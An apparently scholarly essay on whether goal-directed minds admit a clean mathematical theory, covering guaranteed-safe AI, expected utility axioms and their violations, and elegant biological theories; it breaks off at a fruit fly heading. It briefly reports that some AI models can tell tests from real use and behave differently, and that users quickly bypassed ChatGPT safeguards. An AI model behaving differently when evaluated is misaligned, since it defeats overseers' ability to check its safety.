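# Should we expect a clean mathematical theory of agency and values?

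## What a clean theory would be, and why it matters for AI safety

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), like psychologists and philosophers before them, disagree about whether minds that pursue goals can be described by a short mathematical theory. In physics, a few equations describe the motion of planets, pendulums and cannonballs. Some researchers expect a similar theory for goal-directed minds, and a few expect one even for what people value. Others think a mind is a collection of tools that evolution or training added one at a time, and that no short theory will describe it. The disagreement matters for AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, because it affects how anyone could know that a system is safe.

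In the hopeful case, a developer could prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes what this would require. The developer needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable changes. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification in the world as modelled. The proof might cover every possible input. If that isn't feasible, the developer might settle for a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

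Such a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe an automatic search procedure tasked with building an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, and a proof about the simulation would have missed it. A proof also requires the system to be in a form that allows proofs, and it is unclear how much of intelligence can be put in that form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket and can usually write it down as a program, but cannot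 write down the algorithm by which they recognise their own mother.

Without a theory, developers have to test a system, monitor it in use and patch what goes wrong, which is roughly how the industry works today. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". The company releases systems in steps, measures what they do, and stacks safeguards so that harm would occur only if all of them failed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that developers in general were adopting this layered approach. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the reason in *An Alien Mind*: "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization", meaning a theory of how a system will behave in situations unlike those it met in training. Pachocki concludes that the ability to check alignment methods by experiment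 arguably matters more, for now, than the methods themselves.

Experiments can teach us a lot, but they have known gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also consider a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a failure. This record doesn't establish a failure rate below one per million miles, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. Inferring a failure rate from the record also assumes that road conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. AI systems add a difficulty that cars do not, because some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety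 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

In its defence, OpenAI argues that AI improves gradually enough for developers to learn from each system how to handle the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years looking for mathematical theories of agents, rejects this. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, its builders should wait until they know how to avoid that. Bridges, for comparison, became much safer once engineers had a deeper theory. By the figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade later, though better materials presumably deserve some of the credit. About three quarters of the early bridges stood even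 without that theory, so the case for theory is strongest where even one failure would be unacceptable.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system whose actions we can usefully predict by assuming that it pursues goals based on its beliefs. A chess program is an agent in this sense, because an opponent who has never seen its code can predict that it will take an undefended queen. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, the independent researcher Altair (2023) has a more demanding picture, in which an agent roughly maximises a utility function, contains a model of the world, and has a boundary with inputs and outputs. Altair lists making this picture exact as an open problem.

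A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, and how it trades them off against each other. For example, someone might have the goal of catching a train because they value loyalty to the friend they are going to see.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected number is

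EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability given the action. Suppose that staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10 to someone, staying dry with one 8, and getting wet 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 7, so the person takes it. At 10% the figure is 9, and the umbrella stays behind.

A neural network is a mathematical function, made of layers of simple operations, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as the next word. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers called weights, of which large networks have billions. Training is the automatic procedure that sets them. In its simplest form it repeats one step:

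θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old)).

Here θ stands for all the weights, L measures the network's error on the training data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Each step nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and training repeats this a great many times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight at every step, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity. Pachocki describes the resulting network as "grown more than designed".

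Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people would want it to. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Pachocki divides the problem into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment concerns whether it holds high-level principles and acts on them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or the situation is new.

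### Description length

A clean theory is a short set of mathematical principles that gives precise predictions or guarantees over a wide range of cases. A system is messy if its behaviour depends on many particular parts, so that any short description of it contains large errors. Computer scientists measure brevity by description length, which is the size of the shortest complete description of something, usually written as a program that produces it.

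The first million digits of pi show no pattern that a reader could spot, yet a program of a few lines prints them all. A phone book of the same length has no such short description. Alphabetical order and repeated surnames save some space, but the numbers have to be listed one by one because nothing about a name determines its number. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) applies this point to minds, using the example of the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half produces the numbers in the second. If intelligence is like that, a mind needs one new special trick after another to become more capable. If intelligence has a simpler structure, adding more of what is already there may improve a mind a great deal.

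The choice of programming language makes little difference to the measure, because translating between two languages adds only a fixed length. However, no program can compute the description length of everything. Finding a short description shows that a thing is simple, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it is complex, since even the digits of pi look like noise to anyone who does not know where they came from. Sceptics about a clean theory of minds can therefore point to many failed attempts but can hardly ever prove their case. Short programs are so scarce that fewer than one in a thousand binary strings has a description eleven or more digits shorter than itself, which gives the sceptics some initial support. Minds are not random strings, so this support is weak, but it helps explain why sceptics expect the other side to produce the theory.

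A short description can also be useless. If a network learns chess purely by playing against itself, the training code and the random starting numbers determine all its weights, so the network is simple by the strict measure. But nobody can work out from the code how it will answer an unusual opening without running the whole training. A theory can help with safety only if people can calculate with it.

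### Four questions that need separate answers

People who argue about "a theory of agency" are often arguing about different things. One question is whether there is a clean theory of ideal agents, of how something with unlimited time and memory ought to choose. Soares and Fallenstein use chess to illustrate how such a theory can be useful. They point to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of perfect play, in which a player lays out every possible continuation as a branching tree and works backwards from the final positions. No computer can build the full tree, but it defines precisely what a good move is, so a programmer can explain why a given heuristic (a rule that works in a limited range of cases and isn't derived from a general principle) ought to help.

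Whether there is a clean theory of the agents that exist, such as people, animals and present AI systems, is a separate question. Grandmasters do not build Shannon's tree, and someone who knew only the tree would predict their mistakes badly. There could also be a theory of training, which would describe how a network's weights change and what sort of network results, and might do so without mentioning goals. Simon and colleagues compare such a theory to physics, the study of mechanisms inside a finished network to biology, and the study of the network's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology.

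The remaining question is about the content of human values. An engineer who understood agents and training perfectly would still have to decide what an AI should aim at, and what people care about may have no short description. Soares and Fallenstein therefore separate the problem of building a system that reliably pursues its given goals from the problem of specifying good goals.

A system can follow a simple law in the aggregate even when its details are very complicated, as a gas does. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each colliding billions of times a second, so a full record of their paths would be enormous. Yet the gas's pressure, volume and temperature obey a short law, PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Heating the air in a sealed, rigid tank from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10%, whatever the individual molecules are doing. Training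 could likewise follow short laws in the aggregate and still produce networks that are messy inside.

Simon and colleagues hope for a theory of this aggregate kind, and they acknowledge that the work they describe favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. This is a real limitation for safety. The builder of a tank mostly needs to know the average pressure, but an AI system that behaves well on average might still do one catastrophic thing.

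### Tests of a clean theory

Simon and colleagues want their theory of training to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Theories of agents and values need a slightly different list, in which four tests matter most. Such a theory should rest on few principles, so that it explains more than it assumes. It should make quantitative predictions that an observation could contradict. It should have a stated range of validity. And its conclusions should still hold when its assumptions are only approximately true, because no real agent will satisfy them exactly.

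The gas law passes all four. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. This is false of every real gas, but for air at everyday pressures the resulting error is well under 1%. The law breaks down at very high pressures or close to the point where the gas turns liquid, and engineers know roughly where this happens.

Survival under approximation is the easiest of these to overlook. Dalrymple and colleagues give a standard calculation from safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of one in *n*, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of one in *n*², or one in a million when *n* is 1,000. But if 5% of each component's failures have a common cause that disables both, the joint rate rises to about fifty in a million. The mathematics was right and the independence assumption was nearly right, yet the answer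 was off by a factor of about fifty. Anyone who multiplies together the failure rates of several safeguards around an AI system risks the same error.

Other idealisations are useful even when their assumptions don't hold exactly. In a fictional dialogue about rocketry, MIRI imagines a theorem that a rocket would reach the Moon if it travelled through a perfect vacuum. Real rockets start out in wind and weather, but engineers who have the theorem can add steering jets to correct for the difference. Without it, they would not know where to point the rocket. People have to check whether each theorem about agents is more like the vacuum or more like the independent components.

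### The two positions

People who expect a clean theory think that capable minds have something in common because they all have to get things done in a world they only partly know. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the engineering project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) takes the theory of computation as its model. Alan Turing worked out what computers in general can do before anyone had built a modern one, and his results hold whatever the machine is made of. Someone can expect a clean theory without believing that present minds are tidy or that a theory would make AI completely safe. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave and does not aim at provably safe AI. But Salamon and colleagues argue that if intelligence is intelligible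 enough, people may be able to design systems far above the human level that are transparent enough to be demonstrably safe. They would also expect human-level AI to arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning.

Those who expect mess think that intelligence is mostly an accumulation of particular solutions. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a set of specialized tools suited to the environment in which people evolved. Within AI, the "scruffies" held a similar view and built systems from whatever worked, while the "neats" wanted principles. The researcher Richard Ngo has since likened this contrast to the one between momentum, which an equation captures, and evolutionary fitness, which no equation captures. One critic, in a long reply to Altair, suggests that the theory of computation may be a rare case of an intuitive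 idea that turned out to have a neat formal core. People on this side can still welcome precise mathematical theories of particular parts. They expect AI to develop gradually, through black-box methods, and to produce systems too complicated to allow proofs or advance control, as Salamon and colleagues describe this outlook.

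## The utility axioms and the people who broke them, 1926 to 1979

The best-known candidate for a clean theory of ideal agents is expected utility theory, which philosophers, mathematicians and economists developed between 1926 and 1954. They stated a few conditions on choices that most people find hard to reject, and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising a utility function.

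The British philosopher Frank Ramsey took the first step in a 1926 essay published after his death. He proposed to measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. Someone who would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow believes in rain to degree 0.6. If the same person would also pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently showed that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be sold a Dutch book.

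### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave preferences a similar treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and added the full proof in the edition of 1947. Their subject was lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. A sure outcome is a lottery with a single entry. Textbooks now usually state four axioms about how a person ranks lotteries:

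- Completeness: given any two lotteries L and M, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they rank L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, they rank L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if they prefer L to M and M to N, there is some probability *p* at which they are indifferent between M and a gamble that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise.
- Independence: they prefer L to M exactly when they prefer "L with probability *p*, otherwise N" to "M with probability *p*, otherwise N", for every N and every *p* above zero.

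If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that they rank L at least as high as M exactly when

Σ L(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ M(*o*) × *u*(*o*),

where L(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery L. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The converse holds too, and Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, proves both directions. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

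An example shows how the numbers are constructed. Suppose a person could win a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, a week in England, or nothing, and prefers them in that order. The long tour gets a utility of 1 and nothing gets a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of winning the long tour, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good to the person as a guaranteed week in England. If that chance is 60%, the week in England has a utility of 0.6.

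Suppose a lottery offers a 50% chance of the week in England, a 20% chance of the long tour and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, we can replace the week in England with its equivalent, a 60% chance of the long tour, without making the lottery any better or worse. The lottery then gives a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 50% chance of the long tour, which is also its expected utility. Any lottery over these prizes reduces to a chance of the long tour in the same way, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

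The utility function in this proof only summarizes the person's choices. The proof does not concern what goes on in their head, and they may never have heard of utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for roulette but less so for most decisions. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every way the world might turn out. An agent who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a home win for the local football team must think rain more likely. From such preferences and seven axioms, Savage derived both a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome. Savage replaced independence with the sure-thing principle: if two acts lead to the same result in some circumstances, that result should not affect the choice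 between them.

This is about as clean as a theory gets, since a handful of axioms yield beliefs, values and a rule for combining them, whatever the agent is deciding about. Economists later used it to describe real people. Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) summarises the assumption of the time, that all reasonable people would wish to obey the axioms and that most people actually do, most of the time.

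### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that people who break them can end up worse off by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. If they start with C, they will pay a dealer $1 to trade it for B, another $1 to trade B for A, and another $1 to trade A for C. They then have what they started with but are $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

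A person who sees where the trades are leading can avoid the money pump by turning down the first one. The argument also applies only to cyclic preferences. Someone who cannot rank two careers violates completeness, but can avoid losing money by refusing to trade. Philosophers have built more elaborate money pumps for the other axioms, but these need further assumptions about how people plan ahead. Writers on AI safety later used the argument to predict what advanced AI systems would be like, an inference that others dispute.

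### Allais and Ellsberg

The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample in 1953. In the dollar version, the first choice is between A, $1 million for certain, and B, which gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between C, an 11% chance of $1 million, and D, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A and D.

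No utility function allows this. Set the utility of nothing at 0, as the theorem permits. Choosing A over B then means that

*u*(1m) > 0.89 *u*(1m) + 0.10 *u*(5m), and therefore 0.11 *u*(1m) > 0.10 *u*(5m).

Choosing D over C means that 0.10 *u*(5m) > 0.11 *u*(1m), which is the opposite. The contradiction holds no matter how cautious the person is or how little they care about the extra $4 million.

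Savage, who had picked the forbidden pattern when Allais first posed the problem, recast it as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, and C and D differ on those tickets in the same way. By the sure-thing principle, the other 89 tickets should not affect either choice. Savage concluded that his original answer was a mistake and switched from D to C. Allais thought the answer was reasonable and the axiom was at fault.

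In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg raised a similar problem for Savage's probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies they think black is more likely. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds.

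### Simon's objection

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, raised a different objection in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), arguing that people lack the information and computing power the theory presupposes. They would have to foresee every possible outcome, rank all of them on one scale and attach probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or even can, carry out these computations in choices of any complexity.

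In Simon's alternative, later known as bounded rationality, people look for an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. The seller raises this standard if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. The seller doesn't know the probabilities of all future offers, which would be needed to work out the best asking price.

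In chess, the shortcut lets a player find a good move while ignoring nearly all of Shannon's tree, which defines the best move. From a position in the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each side. Simon took two such positions, searched only for a move that led to a clearly won position, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Simon argued that people generally don't know how much time and effort further thinking will take either, so we can't assume that the seller includes these in the calculation and stops searching at the optimal moment. People may also lack a common scale for the things they care about, such as the salary, climate and prestige of two jobs. The completeness axiom then fails before any calculation starts.

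This realism made Simon's model less complete. If several options are good enough, the chooser takes whichever they examine first, and Simon admitted he had no theory of that order. The model also doesn't specify where the standard of "good enough" starts. Each application therefore needs facts about the particular chooser that a theory of maximisers would not need.

Savage and the economist Milton Friedman had already offered a defence against complaints of this kind in 1948. They compared the consumer to an expert billiards player who doesn't know the equations of motion but makes shots as if he had solved them. On this view, it doesn't matter whether people compute expected utilities as long as the theory predicts their choices, which experiments could test.

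### Tversky's gamblers

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's preferences among five gambles, *a* to *e*. The prize fell in steps of 25 cents, from $5.00 for *a* to $4.00 for *e*, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Participants saw each chance as a black sector on a disc, with no number. Tversky expected that some of them, when comparing neighbouring gambles, would ignore the small difference in odds and choose the larger prize, but would notice the odds when comparing *a* with *e*.

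Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student preferred *a* to *b* 75% of the time, *b* to *c* 85%, *c* to *d* 80% and *d* to *e* 85%, but preferred *a* to *e* only 15% of the time. Six of the eight showed cycles, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain they had obeyed it.

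This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who change their minds between sessions can produce a cycle in the percentages without ever having cyclic preferences. Someone who spends a third of their time with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every ranking is transitive. Such changes of mind do not fully explain the results of the student above, who preferred *a* to *d* 45% of the time and *d* to *e* 85%. If every ranking had been transitive, *a* should have beaten *e* at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20, and it did so 3 times. But with so few choices, that gap could easily be chance.

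Birnbaum and Gutierrez, in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007), trace the long controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was still lacking. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications agreed with Tversky but later ones cast doubt on his findings. People's preferences may therefore be close to transitive, at least outside experiments designed to produce intransitivity.

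### Prospect theory

The independence axiom did much worse. Kahneman and Tversky gave questionnaires to students and university staff in Israel, where the median family income was about 3,000 pounds a month. The choices were all hypothetical, which is a weakness, though groups in Stockholm and Michigan answered similarly. In a version of Allais's problem with ordinary sums of money, 82% of 72 people chose 2,400 pounds for certain over a gamble with a slightly larger top prize and a 1% risk of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 pounds from both options, 83% preferred the gamble. At least 61% made both choices, which together fit no utility function.

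The holiday prizes used above to illustrate the theorem come from the same study. Of 72 people, 78% preferred a guaranteed week in England to a 50% chance of the three-week tour, so for them the week must have a utility above 0.5. But 67% preferred a 5% chance of the three-week tour to a 10% chance of the week, which requires the week's utility to be below 0.5. More than half of the respondents made both choices, so the procedure for deriving utilities cannot assign the week a utility for them.

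Preferences reversed for losses. While 80% preferred a sure gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The most awkward result for economists came from a comparison of two groups. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that they had received 1,000 pounds and could add either a certain 500 or an even chance of 1,000. They told the other that they had received 2,000 and must accept either a certain loss of 500 or an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but 84% of the first group took the sure amount and 69% of the second took the gamble.

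Kahneman and Tversky's replacement, prospect theory, has people first simplify the options and code them as gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. They then value a gamble that offers *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q* at

V = π(*p*) *v*(*x*) + π(*q*) *v*(*y*).

The function *v* flattens out for large gains and large losses, and is steeper for losses than for gains. The function π turns probabilities into decision weights. It gives small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The weights of *p* and 1 − *p* tend to add up to less than 1, which makes certain outcomes especially attractive. This produces the Allais pattern. The two common choices in the 2,400-pound problem are compatible if π(0.66) + π(0.34) is less than 1.

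Prospect theory keeps the general form of expected utility, so these experiments didn't show that human choice is lawless. However, its curves come from data rather than axioms, and its first stage, in which people simplify their options, is less precise than its equation. People can simplify the same options in different orders and reach different answers, and Kahneman and Tversky avoided problems where this might happen. They also thought that a full account of insurance would need social norms, the value of security and much else. The original theory covered only gambles with a few outcomes, but Tversky and Kahneman (1992) extended it to gambles with any number.

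### "Should", not "do"

The standard reply is that the axioms describe how people should choose, so mistakes do not refute them any more than bad sums refute arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility this way, but notes that classical economics often used it to describe what people do. The critics' own work gives the reply some support. Most of Tversky's participants said that people's preferences should be transitive. Kahneman and Tversky called some consequences of prospect theory "normatively unacceptable" and expected people to correct such inconsistencies once they noticed them.

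But a theory of how people should choose doesn't predict what they will do, and no observation can contradict it. Economists who wanted predictions still needed a theory of actual decisions, and Simon complained in his 1978 Nobel lecture that leading figures such as Friedman had put that study outside economics. Defending the axioms this way also makes it harder to learn what people value from what they choose. The theorem turns choices into utilities only if the choices obey the axioms. When people turn down a gamble described as a gain and accept the same gamble described as a loss, the axioms don't help decide which choice reflects what they want.

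A defender can avoid this retreat by describing the outcomes more finely. Perhaps winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than ordinary bad luck. Let $1 million be worth 100, $5 million 120, ordinary nothing 0, and nothing with regret −200. Then A is worth 100 and B is worth 89 + 12 − 2 = 99, while C is worth 11 and D is worth 12, so the Allais pattern of choosing A and D maximises expected utility. This may describe some people correctly. But if the theorist can add a new outcome whenever a choice looks wrong, every pattern of choice fits some utility function, so the theory rules nothing out.

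Not everyone accepts the axioms as a standard for ideal agents, either. The encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility lists four challenges: infinite value, goods that people cannot compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Roughly, these challenge continuity, completeness, Savage's probabilities and independence, respectively. Transitivity has the widest support of the axioms, but Tversky doubted that breaking even this one is always irrational. Comparing options one feature at a time saves effort and usually gives nearly the right answer. This method fails when somebody designs the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done.

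## Elegant theories in biology that failed, and some that lasted, from 1952

Expected utility theory started from axioms, and psychologists tested it on people afterwards. Several biological theories of the 1950s also started from a few assumptions about how a good solution ought to work. Biologists have since found out what cells and embryos do, so we can check those theories. Brains evolved too, so people who argue about a theory of minds often look to biology for precedents.

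### The comma-free code

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which 20 kinds are common. A gene specifies their order with a sequence of chemical bases. There are four kinds of base, written A, C, G and U in RNA, the molecule that carries the gene's message to the machinery that builds proteins. Pairs of bases can distinguish only 4 × 4 = 16 amino acids, so a code with words of fixed length needs at least three bases per word. There are 64 such triplets, and in the mid-1950s nobody knew why they should specify only 20 amino acids.

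Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) suggested in *Comma-less Codes* that the genetic code itself determines where each triplet begins. The string ACGACG contains the triplet ACG, but also CGA and GAC if reading starts at the wrong letter. They supposed that only triplets read from the right place code for amino acids, so that any triplet straddling two others is nonsense.

The number of possible words then follows in two steps. AAA cannot be a word, because in AAAAAA a reader could find it in several places. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets. And if ACG is a word, its rotations CGA and GAC must be nonsense, because both appear in ACGACG. The 60 triplets form 20 groups of three rotations, and each group can supply at most one word:

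(64 − 4) / 3 = 20.

Crick and his co-authors also showed that a code can reach this limit. One such code puts the letters in the order A, C, G, U and accepts a triplet if its second letter comes later in that order than its first, and its third does not come later than its second. Exactly 20 triplets qualify. A reader who starts one letter late gets a triplet whose second letter does not come later than its first, and a reader who starts two letters late gets one whose third letter comes later than its second, so neither triplet is a word.

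The derivation has no adjustable numbers and gives exactly the right answer. According to Roth, in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, it dominated thinking in the field for years, although its inventors had called their assumptions "too precarious" to inspire much confidence. Caution was justified because it is easy to get 20 from three-letter words in a four-letter alphabet, and theorists knew that was the number they needed. The physicist George Gamow had already derived 20 from a different scheme, in which amino acids fitted into diamond-shaped holes in DNA and neighbouring code words overlapped. Crick pointed out that changing one base in such a code would usually change two or three neighbouring amino acids, whereas known variants of a protein could differ in just one. A code that ignored the order of letters within a triplet would also have exactly 20 words.

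Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961) refuted the comma-free code with an experiment reported in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*. They broke open bacteria and gave the extract an artificial RNA made only of U. The amount of radioactive phenylalanine, one of the 20 amino acids, that ended up in protein rose from 44 to 39,800 counts per minute per milligram. RNA made only of A or only of C left it near 44. So a string of Us codes for phenylalanine, but in a comma-free code it should produce nothing. Nirenberg and Matthaei could not yet tell how many Us made up one word, and researchers only later established that it was three. The result contradicted the comma-free code either way, because any such code with words longer than one letter has to exclude words that repeat a single letter.

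Cells find the right triplets more simply, by starting at a fixed point and counting in threes. Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, inferred this from mutations that add or remove a base in a virus that infects bacteria. One such mutation shifts the reading of everything after it and ruins the gene. A nearby mutation of the opposite kind can restore the correct reading. For 28 pairs of opposite mutations, they predicted that 19 would give a working gene and 9 would not, and all 28 predictions were right. Combining three mutations of the same kind also restored function in all six cases they tried, as expected if bases are read in threes. The 1956 note had mentioned reading from one end but set the idea aside for lack of evidence.

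In the actual code, 61 triplets stand for amino acids and three mean "stop". *Evolution and multilevel optimization of the genetic code* (2007) explains why the comma-free code would have worked badly in cells. Most of its triplets stand for no amino acid, so most single-letter mutations would wreck a protein, while in the real code only about one in 20 creates a new stop signal. The mathematician Solomon Golomb, who worked on such codes, later said the method of the time was to ask "How would Nature have done it, if she were as clever ..."

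*Ode to the Code* (Hayes 2004) describes the search for another principle behind the genetic code. Crick suggested in the 1960s that the assignment of triplets to amino acids might be a "frozen accident", arbitrary at first and then too deeply embedded to change. Others noticed that similar triplets tend to stand for chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage from errors. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with a million random alternatives and found only one that limited the damage better. They measured damage by one chemical property, roughly how strongly an amino acid attracts water. For electric charge, 56% of the random codes in an earlier comparison did better than the real one. Selection against errors probably explains part of the pattern, but nobody can derive the table's 64 entries from it.

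### Turing's theory of patterns

Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, asked how an embryo that starts as a nearly uniform ball of cells can acquire a pattern. He imagined substances that react inside cells and diffuse between them. For two substances with concentrations X and Y, the theory is

∂X/∂t = f(X, Y) + D_X ∇²X

∂Y/∂t = g(X, Y) + D_Y ∇²Y.

The functions f and g are the rates at which chemical reactions produce X and Y, and D_X and D_Y measure how fast each diffuses. The term ∇²X is positive where there is less X than in the surroundings and negative where there is more, so diffusion raises low concentrations and lowers high ones.

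Diffusion normally destroys patterns, as when a drop of ink spreads through water. Turing found that it can also create them, and gave an example with two neighbouring cells, in which f = 5X − 6Y + 1 and g = 6X − 7Y + 1. X speeds up the production of both substances, so biologists would now call it an activator. Y slows both down and is an inhibitor. When both concentrations equal 1 in both cells, nothing changes. Suppose that by chance the left cell has slightly more of each, at X = 1.06 and Y = 1.02, and the right cell slightly less, at 0.94 and 0.98. For each unit of difference between the cells, the activator diffuses at a rate of 0.5 and the inhibitor at 4.5. The left cell then changes as follows:

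| Rate of change in the left cell | Activator X | Inhibitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| From chemical reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| From diffusion into the right cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Total | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The right cell changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the small difference between the cells grows exponentially. Most of the extra inhibitor in the left cell diffuses into the right cell and suppresses the activator there. Without diffusion, it would build up in the left cell and bring both substances back to 1.

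The general condition for a pattern to form is short-range activation combined with long-range inhibition. With Turing's reaction rates in a large sheet of tissue, the inhibitor has to diffuse more than 1.96 times as fast as the activator, or the tissue stays uniform. Above that ratio, a peak of activator prevents other peaks from forming nearby but not far away, so peaks form at regular distances. Green and Sharpe, in *Positional information and reaction-diffusion*, stress that every peak arises in the same way, without instructions specific to its position. The peaks can be spots or stripes, depending on how their growth levels off.

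Turing called the model "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". Most biologists ignored it for two decades. In *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, Ball (2015) attributes this partly to the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953, which drew attention to genes. The embryologist Conrad Waddington thought the mechanism too unreliable to produce anything but mottled patches on unimportant surfaces.

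### Stripes in the fruit fly

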